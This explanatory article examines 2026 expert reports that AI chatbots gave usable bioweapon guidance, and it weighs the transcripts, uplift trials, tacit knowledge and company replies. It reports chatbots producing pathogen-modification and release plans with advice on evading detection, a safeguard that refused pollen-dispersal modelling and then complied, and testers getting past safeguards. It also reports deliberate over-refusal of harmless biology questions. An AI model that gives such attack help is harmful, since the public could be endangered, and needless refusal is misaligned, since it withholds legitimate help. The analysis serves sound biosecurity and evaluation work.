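# Expert reports that AI chatbots give usable bioweapon instructions, and how to judge them

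## What is claimed, and the five questions it raises

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions on almost any subject, including the biology of dangerous pathogens (microbes that cause disease). In April 2026, the New York Times article *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* reported that biologists had shared more than a dozen chatbot conversations with the newspaper's journalists. Some of these scientists test the systems for the companies that make them, and they said the answers could help someone carry out a biological attack. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the three chatbots, replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let anyone cause harm. The dispute is hard to settle partly because the two sides are often answering different questions about the same text.

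### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot is built around a large language model, a program that has learned patterns from an immense quantity of text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes how developers make one. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the model's internal connections whenever it makes a mistake. In post-training, they refine the model by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising the others. Then they put it inside a product with a chat window, web access and filters. When a user types a question, the model generates a reply piece by piece from the patterns it has learned, sometimes after writing out intermediate steps.

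None of this guarantees that the reply is true. Models sometimes present false information as fact, which researchers call hallucination. This has become less common, but Bengio and colleagues found that even leading models still gave confident wrong answers at significant rates. A faulty laboratory protocol can therefore have the same numbered format and assured tone as a sound one, and a reader without training in the field has little basis for telling them apart.

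Companies add safeguards meant to prevent harmful use. They train the model to refuse certain requests, filter questions and answers, monitor for signs of misuse, and ban offending accounts. They use several safeguards together because each one sometimes fails. Researchers still get past the best of them, though less often than they used to. A developer who publishes a model for anyone to download gives up most of this protection. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) points out that monitoring and withdrawing access only work on a system the developer still controls.

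In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because, after their own testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This does not necessarily contradict what the companies said about the conversations in 2026, because a company can believe that its model might help someone and also that one particular answer would not.

Deciding what a chatbot should refuse is hard because much of biology is dual-use, meaning it serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. Weapons work shares materials and methods with ordinary research, and a filter that blocked every question about dangerous pathogens would also block people who develop vaccines. Companies therefore meant to allow some of the answers that look alarming, and some of what chatbots refuse to provide is in textbooks.

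Companies hire people to look for harmful behaviour in their products by deliberately attacking them, a practice called red-teaming. It is a good way to discover that a failure is possible, but it does not measure how often ordinary users would encounter that failure. Expert testers also know what to ask and can spot mistakes in the reply, whereas someone without that background might get a worse answer from the same system and not know it.

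### From an idea to an attack

Broadly, an attacker has to choose an agent (a pathogen, or a toxin, which is a poison of biological origin), acquire it or the materials to make it, produce it in a harmful form and quantity, and release it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, also divides the process into steps, from malicious intention to deliberate release, and asks where AI tools affect each one. The division is useful because an attacker who gets help with one step still has to complete the others.

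Suppose, using invented numbers, that a would-be attacker has a one in ten chance of getting through each of the four stages, and that success at one doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. The chance of getting through all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. A chatbot that raised the chance at one stage to nine in ten would raise the overall chance to nine in 10,000, which is nine times higher but still small. If it did the same at two stages, the overall chance would be 81 in 10,000.

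Real barriers are less neat than that, but the experts Luca Righetti interviewed reasoned in much the same way. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), a study for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti reports that many of them saw no single hard step that blocks every attempt, and none that would make every attempt succeed if it were removed. They compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Removing one barrier raises the risk by an amount that depends on how strong the others are, and removing several can multiply it.

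### Who is asking

How useful a chatbot's answer is depends on who receives it. Righetti sorts possible attackers by skill and money. The lowest level is one to five people, educated to undergraduate level at most, with a basic home set-up and between $10,000 and $1 million. The next is equally small groups with similar funds, whose members hold relevant doctorates and may have access to a university laboratory. Larger groups follow, and the highest level is a world-class team, probably backed by a state, that can spend $100 million to $10 billion. Three broad types are usually enough for reading the evidence: novices (people with little or no laboratory experience, though each study sets its own limit), trained biologists, and state programmes.

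Chan and colleagues suggest that someone with basic university biology may benefit more from a chatbot than a complete beginner, because that person can ask a more precise question and judge the reply. Specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with experiments that go wrong. State programmes gain less relative to what they already have, but even a modest improvement could matter a great deal because they have large staffs and advanced facilities to make use of it. Insiders are a separate worry because they can bypass checks on identity and authorisation, which makes chatbot safeguards less effective against them.

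Much of this is reasoning, with little measurement to support it yet. Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing debate over whether AI mainly makes skilled attackers more efficient or lets unskilled people do what they otherwise could not. People also get stuck at different steps. A beginner may never get a laboratory procedure to work, while Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, told The New York Times that a major problem for experienced actors is turning a virus into a weapon, not necessarily making the virus.

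### The record of past attacks

Biological attacks by terrorists and criminals have been rare, and nearly all have been small. *From pandemics to preparedness*, a review of biosecurity threats, reports 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, plus 24 biocrimes between 1990 and 2015. The second paper's totals include hoaxes, threats and attacks that hurt nobody. Of the 42 incidents, only the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States killed anyone, and five people died. The 24 biocrimes killed one person in total.

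Counting only deaths would miss some of the harm from attacks. In 1984 a religious group in Oregon made 751 people ill without killing anyone. Money has not guaranteed success. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, according to an estimate that Righetti cites, but its 1993 biological attack in Tokyo infected no one.

No such attack has caused mass deaths, and according to The New York Times most experts think a major catastrophe remains unlikely. But an effective weapon could kill millions, so people in this field argue over even small changes in the likelihood of a catastrophe.

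How reassuring the record is depends on the reason for it. According to Righetti, the most common explanation is that such attacks are technically difficult and, partly for that reason, few people try. If so, the record comes from a period when the attacks were difficult, and it cannot show what would happen if chatbots made them easier.

### Uplift and baseline

Whether chatbots lower them is a question about uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. The baseline is what the same person could do without the AI system, which in most studies means with ordinary internet search. Suppose that 30 out of 100 beginners complete a laboratory exercise with a chatbot's help. The uplift is two percentage points if 28 out of 100 similar beginners complete it with search alone, and 27 points if only three do. Uplift therefore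 can't be calculated from the chatbot group's result alone, and a transcript doesn't provide even that result.

A person can attempt a task for the first time only once, so researchers can't compare the same person's first attempt with and without a chatbot. Instead they run uplift trials, which compare people who have an AI system with people who do not. The better trials assign participants to the two groups at random. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several ways such a trial can go wrong. People in the comparison group may secretly use a chatbot, or a company may update the model during the trial. Search engines also now show AI-written answers above their results, so an "internet only" group is no longer the same baseline it was in 2023.

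Organisations also use "uplift" differently in official documents, so two claims of "low uplift" may refer to unrelated things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the research organisation RAND applies the term to any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK government's AI institute ties it to bad actors and harmful tasks. Anthropic has a similar focus but doesn't define the method. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next, which doesn't involve human performance.

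### The five questions

A worrying transcript raises five questions: whether the chatbot's answer is authentic, correct, complete, additional to the baseline (uplift), and usable by the person who gets it. These questions are this reference's own aid to reading the evidence, not an established test. As a harmless example, suppose somebody posts a screenshot of a chatbot's instructions for baking sourdough and comments that now anyone can be a baker.

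Authenticity means that the chatbot produced this text, in full, in reply to the question on the screen. A doctored image fails this test, and so does an unaltered one that leaves out an earlier message in which the user pasted in the recipe. The model version and the date also matter, because companies change their products and the same question may get a different answer a month later.

The recipe also has to be correct. Sourdough rises because of live yeast and bacteria in a starter, a fermented mixture of flour and water. A baker who followed instructions to stir the starter into boiling water would kill it, and the loaf would not rise, however confidently the instructions were written. Anyone can check a bread recipe by baking it, but nobody can responsibly test weapon instructions that way, so experts have to judge them from the text or from experiments on harmless stand-in tasks.

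A recipe can be incomplete even if every step is correct. If the first step uses active starter and no step covers how to grow it, a person without a starter can't begin.

Even a flawless bread recipe from a chatbot probably adds nothing to the baseline, because many cookbooks and websites contain the same recipe. A chatbot that could tell from a photograph of a failed loaf that the dough had needed longer to ferment might add more, because search engines are poor at that kind of diagnosis.

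Whether the instructions are usable depends on the reader's skill and equipment. "Shape the dough until it is taut" is enough for a baker but means little to someone who has never handled dough, because part of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to write down. The reader also needs the right equipment, in this case an oven, however clear the instructions are.

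An answer can easily have some of these properties without the others. The cookbook recipe may be authentic, correct, complete and usable but add nothing. The diagnosis of the failed loaf may be wrong even though it goes well beyond anything a search would find. A flawed recipe can still help an experienced baker, who needs it least, because they would notice the boiling water and correct it.

In much of the 2026 dispute, people are answering different questions. A company that says the information is publicly available is disputing that the chatbot's answer adds to the baseline. One that says the answer has too little detail is disputing that it is complete. Sceptics who stress the years of hands-on work needed to make a deadly virus doubt that a novice could use the answer. A biologist who vouches for the science in a transcript is saying that the answer is correct, which can be true even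 if all these objections hold.

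## What the scientists' transcripts show

The transcripts in The New York Times investigation of 29 April 2026 have uses and limits similar to those of a medical case report, in which a physician describes something unexpected that happened to one or a few patients. A case report can show that a patient developed a rash after taking a drug, but not how often this happens, because nobody has counted the people who took the drug and had no rash. It also can't rule out that the patient would have had the rash anyway. Doctors still publish case reports because one of them may be the first sign of a real problem.

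### The conversations

The article draws on more than a dozen conversations but focuses on three scientists. One is David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the federal government on biological threats. An AI company hired him to test a chatbot before its release. Relman said that one evening in the summer of 2025, the chatbot produced a plan for modifying a dangerous pathogen and another for releasing it in public, with advice on how to avoid capture. He was especially disturbed that it was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it".

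Relman declined to name the chatbot, citing a confidentiality agreement with its maker, and asked the newspaper to leave out the pathogen and other specifics. He said the company added some protections after his tests, but not enough. The article attributes its description of the exchange to Relman and doesn't make clear whether any reporter read the transcript. His account is some evidence, because he is an experienced microbiologist, but nobody outside the company can repeat the test or check whether the released product would have responded the same way.

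Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), supplied conversations with chatbots from three companies. Google's Gemini listed five pathogens that could harm the cattle industry and estimated the economic damage from each, and in another conversation it gave advice on avoiding detection. Anthropic's Claude produced a recipe for a new toxin for use on rodents, which Esvelt said a biologist could adapt to people fairly easily. When he asked OpenAI's ChatGPT about dispersing material over a wide area, its first replies contained repeated warnings. It declined to model the spread of biological material, including pollen, on the grounds that the result would be "too easy to repurpose for harm", but then modelled the spread of pollen over a large city.

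The pollen exchange is good evidence that a safeguard was inconsistent, since the refusal and the answer are in the same conversation. It is weaker evidence of danger, because pollen is not a weapon and the article includes no expert check of the calculation. The toxin recipe would be more serious if it worked, but the article mentions no attempt to check. Esvelt withheld some conversations that he considered too dangerous.

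The third scientist works in the Midwest and asked for anonymity because he feared professional reprisals. He asked Google's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and compiles long reports, for a production protocol for a virus that once caused a pandemic. He said the 8,000-word reply was not entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped someone with malicious intent.

A protocol can be partly wrong and still help, depending on where the mistakes are and who is reading. A mistake in a list of supplies may delay the reader by a few weeks, while a mistake in a critical step can make all the other steps useless unless the reader knows enough to correct it. The article doesn't identify where the errors are, and it could hardly have done so without improving the protocol for its readers.

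### What the reviewers made of them

The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". The bioweapons expert Jens Kuhn thought the conversations about logistics could help skilled biologists brainstorm and refine their plans.

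Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in Manhattan who once worked in a Department of Defense laboratory, was more doubtful about what amateurs could do. He compared viruses to the world's finest clocks and asked whether a do-it-yourself person could take a Swiss watch apart and put it back together. But he too was concerned about experienced people using AI. Other reviewers pointed to separate research, including the Virology Capabilities Test, on which ChatGPT outscored 94% of expert virologists.

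The scientists disagree less than the contrast between "realistic" and the Swiss watch suggests. Hanke and Kuhn were talking about planning and release, and Palacios was talking about making the virus. None of the three, as quoted, vouched for a production protocol that a novice could follow. The claim that the 8,000-word protocol would help someone came from the scientist who had asked for it. The article doesn't give a tally of how the seven reviewers divided, so readers can't tell whether the quoted remarks are typical.

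Dozens of experts told the newspaper that AI had meaningfully increased the risk of a biological attack by widening the pool of people who could cause harm. They named it as one of several recent advances, along with the spread of protocols from journals across the internet, online sales of synthetic genetic material, and private laboratories that take on outsourced work. Their opinion rests on much more than these transcripts, so it isn't a second confirmation of them.

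### What the companies replied

OpenAI's spokesperson said that the dispersal example did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Google's spokesperson said that its biologists had reviewed Esvelt's Gemini conversations, which came from an earlier model, and had found the information publicly available and not harmful. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished between producing "plausible-sounding text" and giving people what they would need to act. She said that Anthropic had set Claude to refuse aggressively on biology and accepted that it would sometimes refuse harmless questions.

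Google's reply is about the baseline, Anthropic's is mainly about whether the answer is complete and usable, and OpenAI's is about uplift. All three objections are reasonable in principle, but the published replies give conclusions without the reasoning behind them. Google's biologists may have traced each item to a public source or relied on general familiarity with the field, and outsiders can't tell which.

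Google also said that its newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" requests, including the one for the virus protocol. This suggests that Google thought the old behaviour worth changing, but it isn't an admission that the protocol would have worked, since a company may refuse a request because it can't tell how much an answer would help. The New York Times presented Google's assurance alongside a new report's finding that the company's latest model was worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biological questions.

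### Who has something at stake

An AI company hired Relman, and Esvelt has consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI. This work gives scientists access they wouldn't otherwise have, but it can limit what they may disclose, as Relman's agreement did. Esvelt has warned about synthetic biology for years, and alarming transcripts help him argue that companies should restrict a wider range of biological information to approved users.

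The companies want customers and governments to regard their products as safe, so they have an obvious reason to play down a bad transcript. But Anthropic accepts that the general danger is real, even though it disputes that this particular text was dangerous. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who trained as a biologist, wrote in January 2026 that biology was "by far the area I'm most worried about".

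The newspaper is suing OpenAI, as the article disclosed, for allegedly violating copyright in developing its models. OpenAI denies this. These interests are not evidence that anyone misdescribed a conversation, but they are a reason to give extra weight to the reviewers, who neither produced the transcripts nor sold the chatbots.

### Two demonstrations from 2023

Esvelt had made a similar point three years earlier. According to The New York Times, he asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death, and it gave accurate instructions and listed raw materials to buy. He put the unassembled pieces into test tubes, and a colleague took the box of tubes to a White House meeting on biological risks.

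The colleague was Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector. Bloomberg News' *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* dates the visit to April 2023 and places it in a secure building next to the White House. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) adds that the box was slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube and held a dozen tubes. In both Bloomberg accounts, the chatbot had given the recipe to Casagrande, but in the later newspaper account, Esvelt had asked for it. This small difference shows how details can shift when a demonstration has no published record.

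The box made an impression because it was a physical object. It showed that someone could obtain the materials, which is evidence about suppliers as much as about chatbots. Esvelt, a genetic engineer, could probably have drawn up the list himself and would have noticed an error in it. Nobody assembled the contents, so the demonstration did not show whether a person without his training could assemble them.

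An exercise at MIT came closer to the case people worry about, because the users were not scientists. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a class in which students and instructors without graduate training in science formed three groups of three or four. Each group had an hour to find out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Each group shared one computer with access to GPT-4 and several other chatbots, and members could use search engines on their own devices. Esvelt conceived the study and drafted the paper.

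Within the hour, the chatbots had named four potential pandemic pathogens, pointed the students to published production protocols, and given advice on obtaining materials and outside help. Soice and colleagues judged that an expert would have picked the same protocols. This suggests that the answers were accurate, but it also means that the most important documents were already in the scientific literature. The chatbots helped by leading people who didn't know that literature to the right part of it. They also left out an essential requirement for one of the four pathogens. Soice and colleagues noticed the omission, but there is no sign that the students did.

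The paper describes a "qualitative classroom exercise" without detailed records, based on what each group reported at the end. The only replication was that three groups worked separately. The students had already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics, so they started with a better idea of what to ask than most people would. No group worked without a chatbot, and everyone could also use a search engine, so the results can't separate the effects of the two.

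The conclusions go further than that method can support. Soice and colleagues predict in the abstract that once scientists have credibly identified agents that could cause a pandemic, language models will make them accessible to almost anyone, trained or not. Yet the students ran out of time before they could ask a chatbot to take them through a protocol, and none of them did any laboratory work. The paper also concedes that chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process of reliably causing new pandemics". Soice and colleagues attribute this mainly to limited public knowledge of which agents would cause one, and less to the chatbots' limits. They may be right, but an hour of questions and answers could not test that explanation.

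### How the transcripts do on the five questions

The strongest point of the 2026 transcripts is their authenticity. In their published replies, the companies disputed what the conversations meant but did not deny that their chatbots had produced them. Google said its conversations came from an earlier model. Relman's case is weaker here because nobody can name the product.

An authentic transcript can still be out of date. Google responded to the virus protocol by saying that its newest models behave differently. That doesn't settle the matter, because companies often leave older versions available after they tighten a new one. Sanderford said that Anthropic does this deliberately, since older models are less likely to provide harmful information. A finding about "Claude" or "Gemini" is therefore hard to confirm or refute without a version number.

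It is harder to establish whether the answers are correct, partly because the scientists shared only some of their conversations and the article does not give the total. Chatbots also give different answers when a user repeats a question. Casagrande's company, Gryphon Scientific, had to account for this when Anthropic asked it to red-team its models in 2023. In a statement to a Senate forum, *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023), he reported that his staff wrote several dozen questions covering the whole path to a weapon and asked each one at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or fabricated answers, but they answered almost every question accurately at least sometimes, and some critical questions nearly always.

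The difference between "at least sometimes" and "nearly always" matters a great deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot answers a certain question accurately one time in ten. An expert who asks ten times has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one accurate answer (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and will recognise it. Now suppose that another chatbot is right nine times in ten, and a novice who can't tell good answers from bad asks it ten different questions, once each, and needs every answer to be right. If the errors are independent, that will happen only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The novice would usually end up with a faulty plan, even though this chatbot is much more accurate than the one that could give the expert an alarming transcript.

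Error rates have changed since 2023, as Casagrande expected. With the developers' help, his team asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times of versions that simulated models from months or a year earlier, and those versions did significantly worse. He concluded that the next generation would make fewer of the mistakes he was seeing. The errors of 2023 are therefore no guide to those of 2026, but readers still need to know how many attempts it took to produce each transcript.

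The scientists chose conversations because they were alarming, which makes the chatbots look more dangerous than a random sample would. But Esvelt also withheld the ones he thought most dangerous, and the newspaper left out further specifics. The published examples could therefore overstate what a typical user would get and still understate the worst of what the scientists saw.

Because the text was withheld, the public also cannot judge whether any answer was complete. One protocol ran to 8,000 words, but a long document can still lack a necessary step. The reviewers were better placed to judge, but they could only read the answers, and even a specialist may not notice that a written procedure would fail until someone tries it.

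The transcripts provide almost no evidence about the baseline. The article describes no one who looked for the same information with a search engine, timed the search and compared the results. Casagrande told the senators that red-teaming like his own could not show whether the knowledge was enabling by itself, or whether a chatbot was a better source of it than a search engine "or even a library". The 2026 transcripts were less systematic evidence than his study, which had a fixed set of questions, repeated trials and specialist graders.

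It is uncertain whether someone else could use the answers, because some of the quality of the conversations probably came from Relman's and Esvelt's own expertise. But if Relman's remark about questions he hadn't thought to ask is accurate, the chatbot contributed something an expert had not, and it might do the same for a less expert user. One conversation can't show how common that is.

Despite these limits, a single authentic transcript is enough to disprove a claim that a chatbot never gives out a certain kind of material. Experts are also well placed to find failures that nobody had thought to include in a standard test. Relman said that the company he tested for added protections in response to his report, and Esvelt said that, in response to his, Anthropic changed Claude's filters so that it would refuse to discuss a particular threat to agriculture.

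### A demonstration in Washington

In January 2026, three months before the newspaper's investigation, TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* gave a similar but more tentative account. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, showed the magazine's reporter an app that drew on older models from Google and Anthropic. It displayed what appeared to be step-by-step instructions for producing two dangerous pathogens, and clicking on any step brought up further explanation. The reporter wrote that he was no biologist and "had no way of confirming" that the recipes would have worked.

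Google replied that it couldn't verify the research without reviewing it, and that a specialist should assess both the questions and the answers. Siddharth Hiregowdara, the other co-founder, said independent experts in biology and virology had done so and found the steps "by and large correct". Their review helps, but it leaves the same uncertainty as the anonymous scientist's verdict on his protocol, because the usefulness of a mostly correct procedure depends on which part is wrong. TIME also noted that one of the models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had not reached Anthropic's danger threshold in the company's own uplift trials.

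The nonprofit gave about two dozen private demonstrations in Washington to the offices of lawmakers, national security officials and congressional committees. Hiregowdara recalled that senior staff at one congressional office were shocked, because lobbyists for a major AI company had told them two weeks earlier that guardrails prevented this behaviour. If the lobbyists put it that broadly, the demonstration fairly rebutted their claim, at least for older models. But it was a poor test of whether the instructions would work, since most people in such a meeting would be no better at judging them than the reporter was.

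CivAI, which wants AI developers held responsible for the wider costs of their products, calls its demonstrations "incontrovertible because users can interact with it firsthand". Using an app firsthand shows whether a model produces a certain kind of text, but not whether the text is correct. The reporter saw the output himself and still didn't know if it was correct.

### How others retold and followed up the story

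Such doubts tend to disappear when a story is retold. In 2024, *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, complained that headlines gave the impression that AI put sophisticated biological weapons within reach of any malicious person. After the 2026 investigation, an AI-generated entry in a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, went further than the newspaper had. *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* classifies the episode as an "incident", a category for harm rather than potential risk, and describes the plans as actionable. It supports this partly by citing the separate arrest of a man who had consulted AI. The OECD cautions that such entries do not represent its official views. The investigation did not report that anyone had used the transcripts to hurt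 people.

Daria Alexe, a master's student in intelligence and security studies, gave a more careful reading in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (2026). She argued that the main concern is chatbots' ability to gather scattered public knowledge into a coherent plan. She asked another public chatbot about a virus and compared its replies with the scientific literature. They were broadly accurate and fell short of a complete protocol, but she thought they would still be meaningful to someone with training and a laboratory. Her argument is a good answer to the objection that everything was already public, because finding and organising public information takes work. But Alexe did not measure how much work the chatbot saved, and her test was another case report.

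The most thorough check of chatbot-written attack plans came from outside biology. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes covert tests that GAO investigators ran that spring on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Two of the chatbots produced plans for a bombing and two produced plans for attacks on the electrical grid. Safeguards activated in all four systems, but the investigators got past them, as newspaper reporters did with ChatGPT for the April investigation and as MIT students had in 2023. GAO then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were viable. No reader of the biological transcripts is known to have done as much.

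GAO accepted that the information was not new but was concerned about how quickly chatbots could assemble it. Each chatbot took less than 12 hours to produce a plan that the investigators thought would otherwise take weeks or months. They cautioned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Both caveats matter especially in biology, where a user with a finished plan must still do laboratory work that may take years to learn.

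## What separates usable instructions from general scientific knowledge

Detail is only part of what makes a text usable, although much of the argument over the 2026 transcripts was about detail because the companies said that the answers had too little of it for anyone to act on. A chemistry textbook may correctly explain that mayonnaise holds together because substances in egg yolk coat tiny droplets of oil and stop them from merging, but a person who had never made mayonnaise could not make it from that sentence. A good recipe adds quantities, the order of the steps and a way to rescue a batch that separates. Cookery articles, tips from relatives and bad recipes fall between the two, and no single point separates the science from the instructions.

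### From a fact to a procedure

Usable instructions differ from general scientific knowledge in at least six ways: correctness, specificity, completeness, the order of the steps, fit to the user's situation, and help when something fails.

Some errors in a procedure hardly matter, while others ruin the result. A mayonnaise recipe that names an unsuitable vinegar will still produce mayonnaise, but one that calls for a tablespoon of salt instead of a pinch will make it inedible.

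"Add the oil slowly" is correct, but a beginner may take "slowly" to mean a steady pour. "Add a few drops at a time until the mixture thickens, then a thin stream" leaves less to guess. Specific text can also mislead, because an exact figure from a chatbot looks trustworthy even when it is wrong.

A missing item or a misplaced step can spoil a common school experiment. Pupils measure the acid in vinegar by adding an alkali until the acid is neutralised, using a dye that changes colour when they should stop. If the worksheet leaves out the dye, they can follow it perfectly and get no result. If it lists adding the dye as the last step, they may discover only then that they have added too much alkali, with no way of knowing how much extra they used. People who piece a method together from scattered facts often have to work out the order for themselves.

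Fit depends on where the person is working and what they are working with. A cake recipe that works at sea level may fail in a mountain city, where lower air pressure lets the cake rise too fast and collapse.

Finally, things go wrong even with good instructions. A cook whose mayonnaise has separated can usually save it by whisking the mixture, a little at a time, into a fresh yolk. A printed recipe covers only the failures its writer foresaw, but a person can describe a new problem to a chatbot, or send a photograph, and ask what to do. A chatbot can also improve the fit of its instructions if the user mentions the altitude. A chatbot differs most from a document on these last two dimensions, and a transcript of one exchange shows very little about either, because the user hasn't tried anything yet.

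### "It's already public"

Google defended its Gemini conversations partly by saying that the information was publicly available. The reasoning is that a language model learns mostly from public text, so whatever it gets right about a pathogen is probably public too, and a determined person could find it with a search engine. On this view, the chatbot adds little to what that person could already learn, and making it refuse would mainly inconvenience legitimate users.

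Early research gave this view some support. In a red-team exercise on attack planning, RAND (2024) found that the models' output matched what was already on the internet, and took this as a sign that the models did not substantially increase the risks of such planning. Sara Hooker of Cohere Labs, part of an AI company, and her colleagues reviewed the research on whether chatbots raise the risk by giving people access to information. They found the studies immature and often speculative, and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. Both findings are about models now several generations old, and RAND said that its tests would be more sensitive with more models and more researchers.

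The weak point in the argument is the word "public", which covers both the first page of search results and a footnote in a thesis that nobody has read in twenty years. Each fact in a set can also be public without anyone having published them together.

Like Alexe, people who make the opposite case point to the work of finding and organising the facts. Harvard's Belfer Center names lowered barriers as the most immediate risk of misuse, because chatbots can help people search the literature, reason through protocols and troubleshoot, and can stand in for know-how that used to take decades to acquire. A beginner who doesn't know the name of a technique can't search for it, but can describe the aim to a chatbot and get the name. If the search then brings up five contradictory methods, somebody still has to choose among them, notice the mistakes in the chosen one, and explain the terms it leaves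 undefined.

The comparison with an accountant also supports the other side. People pay accountants because accountants are usually right. A chatbot that confidently chose the wrong method could leave a beginner worse off than an afternoon of confused searching. An accountant's client also only has to sign the form, while a person with a correct laboratory method still has most of the work to do. If that work takes two years, saving three weeks of reading makes little difference, except to people who would have given up during those weeks.

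Both sides could accept every fact in the last three paragraphs, so more examples of alarming or harmless answers won't resolve their disagreement. An uplift trial could, if researchers chose a harmless task of similar difficulty and listed in advance what a person would need to know. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people searching without a chatbot find all ten items on the list in 40 hours, and people using one find them in four. Then the information was public, and the chatbot saved 36 hours. That saving matters if the extra 36 hours of searching would have stopped someone.

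Suppose instead that the searchers find the ten correct items along with six wrong ones and can't tell them apart, while the chatbot users end up with ten correct items and one wrong one. Everything was still public, but the searchers could not have used it. A study that checked only whether each correct item appears online would miss this difference. The "already public" argument would be strongest if the searchers did about as well as the chatbot users in about the same time, and if repeat trials with newer models and people of different skill gave the same result.

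### The same text in different hands

An answer is actionable if it is correct, specific and complete enough for a given person to act on with the skills and materials they can get. Nobody can judge this without knowing who the person is. Scientists write published methods for other scientists, so a phrase such as "titrate to the endpoint" (add the alkali until the dye changes colour) means little to a beginner.

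A company's statement that an answer has too little detail to enable harm may therefore be true for a novice and false for someone with a relevant doctorate. A trained biologist can use a less detailed answer but could also have managed with less help, so a text that is highly actionable for an expert may give that expert very little uplift. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, which makes sense because such people know enough to use the answer but not enough to have written it.

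Experts can also misjudge what a text leaves out, because they fill the gaps without noticing. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of biological weapons at George Mason University, interviewed former weapons scientists from the United States and the Soviet Union. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, she recalled asking one Russian scientist whether a terrorist group could make a particular weapon. He first said it would be easy. But when she asked him to go through the process stage by stage, he thought of something else at each stage that the group would have to know or obtain, and by the end he had decided it wasn't so simple. Former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way.

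She had a thesis and was asking the questions, so her account is not a neutral test. But it suggests that anyone who asks an expert to review a chatbot's answer should have the expert list everything they would need to know that the answer does not contain.

### Knowledge that people can't write down

Some of what the Russian scientist remembered at each stage was probably tacit knowledge. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) traces the idea to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives the example of biologists who describe cells as looking "happy". They learn to recognise such cells by working with them and find it very hard to explain how they can tell.

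James Revill and Catherine Jefferson divided tacit knowledge into three types, adapting a scheme by the sociologist Harry Collins. Weak tacit knowledge is what people could write down but haven't, such as a cook's habit of draining the tomatoes first. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical and has to be learned by doing, like recognizing by feel when dough has been kneaded enough. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group whose members have different expertise. For example, a restaurant kitchen can serve 200 dinners in an evening even though no one there could explain the whole operation.

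A chatbot should be able to help most with the weak type, because many unwritten tips end up in theses, forums and answers to other people's questions. It can describe a somatic skill but can't practise it for the user. It is less clear how much a chatbot helps with communal knowledge. It can answer questions from several disciplines, which is part of what a team provides, but its users still lack experience of making the pieces work together.

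Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, accepted that information technology had already eroded some tacit knowledge, but argued that analysts who ignored the rest would get a distorted picture of the threat. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, complained that policy documents acknowledged tacit knowledge but misdescribed it. A background paper for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, described it as something that websites and ready-made kits could pass on. Marris and colleagues replied that this is partly true of the weak type of tacit knowledge, but fails to recognise skills that people gain through trial and error or from a teacher. Anyone judging a claim that chatbots can "transfer" tacit knowledge likewise needs to ask which type it refers to.

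### What scholars infer from past weapons programmes

The historical case that tacit knowledge matters rests mainly on state programmes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) draws on her interviews and on archives, and concludes that the greatest barrier to making bioweapons is lack of access to specialised knowledge. Living organisms react to small differences in handling and surroundings, so people who work with them need more specialised knowledge than engineers who use predictable materials.

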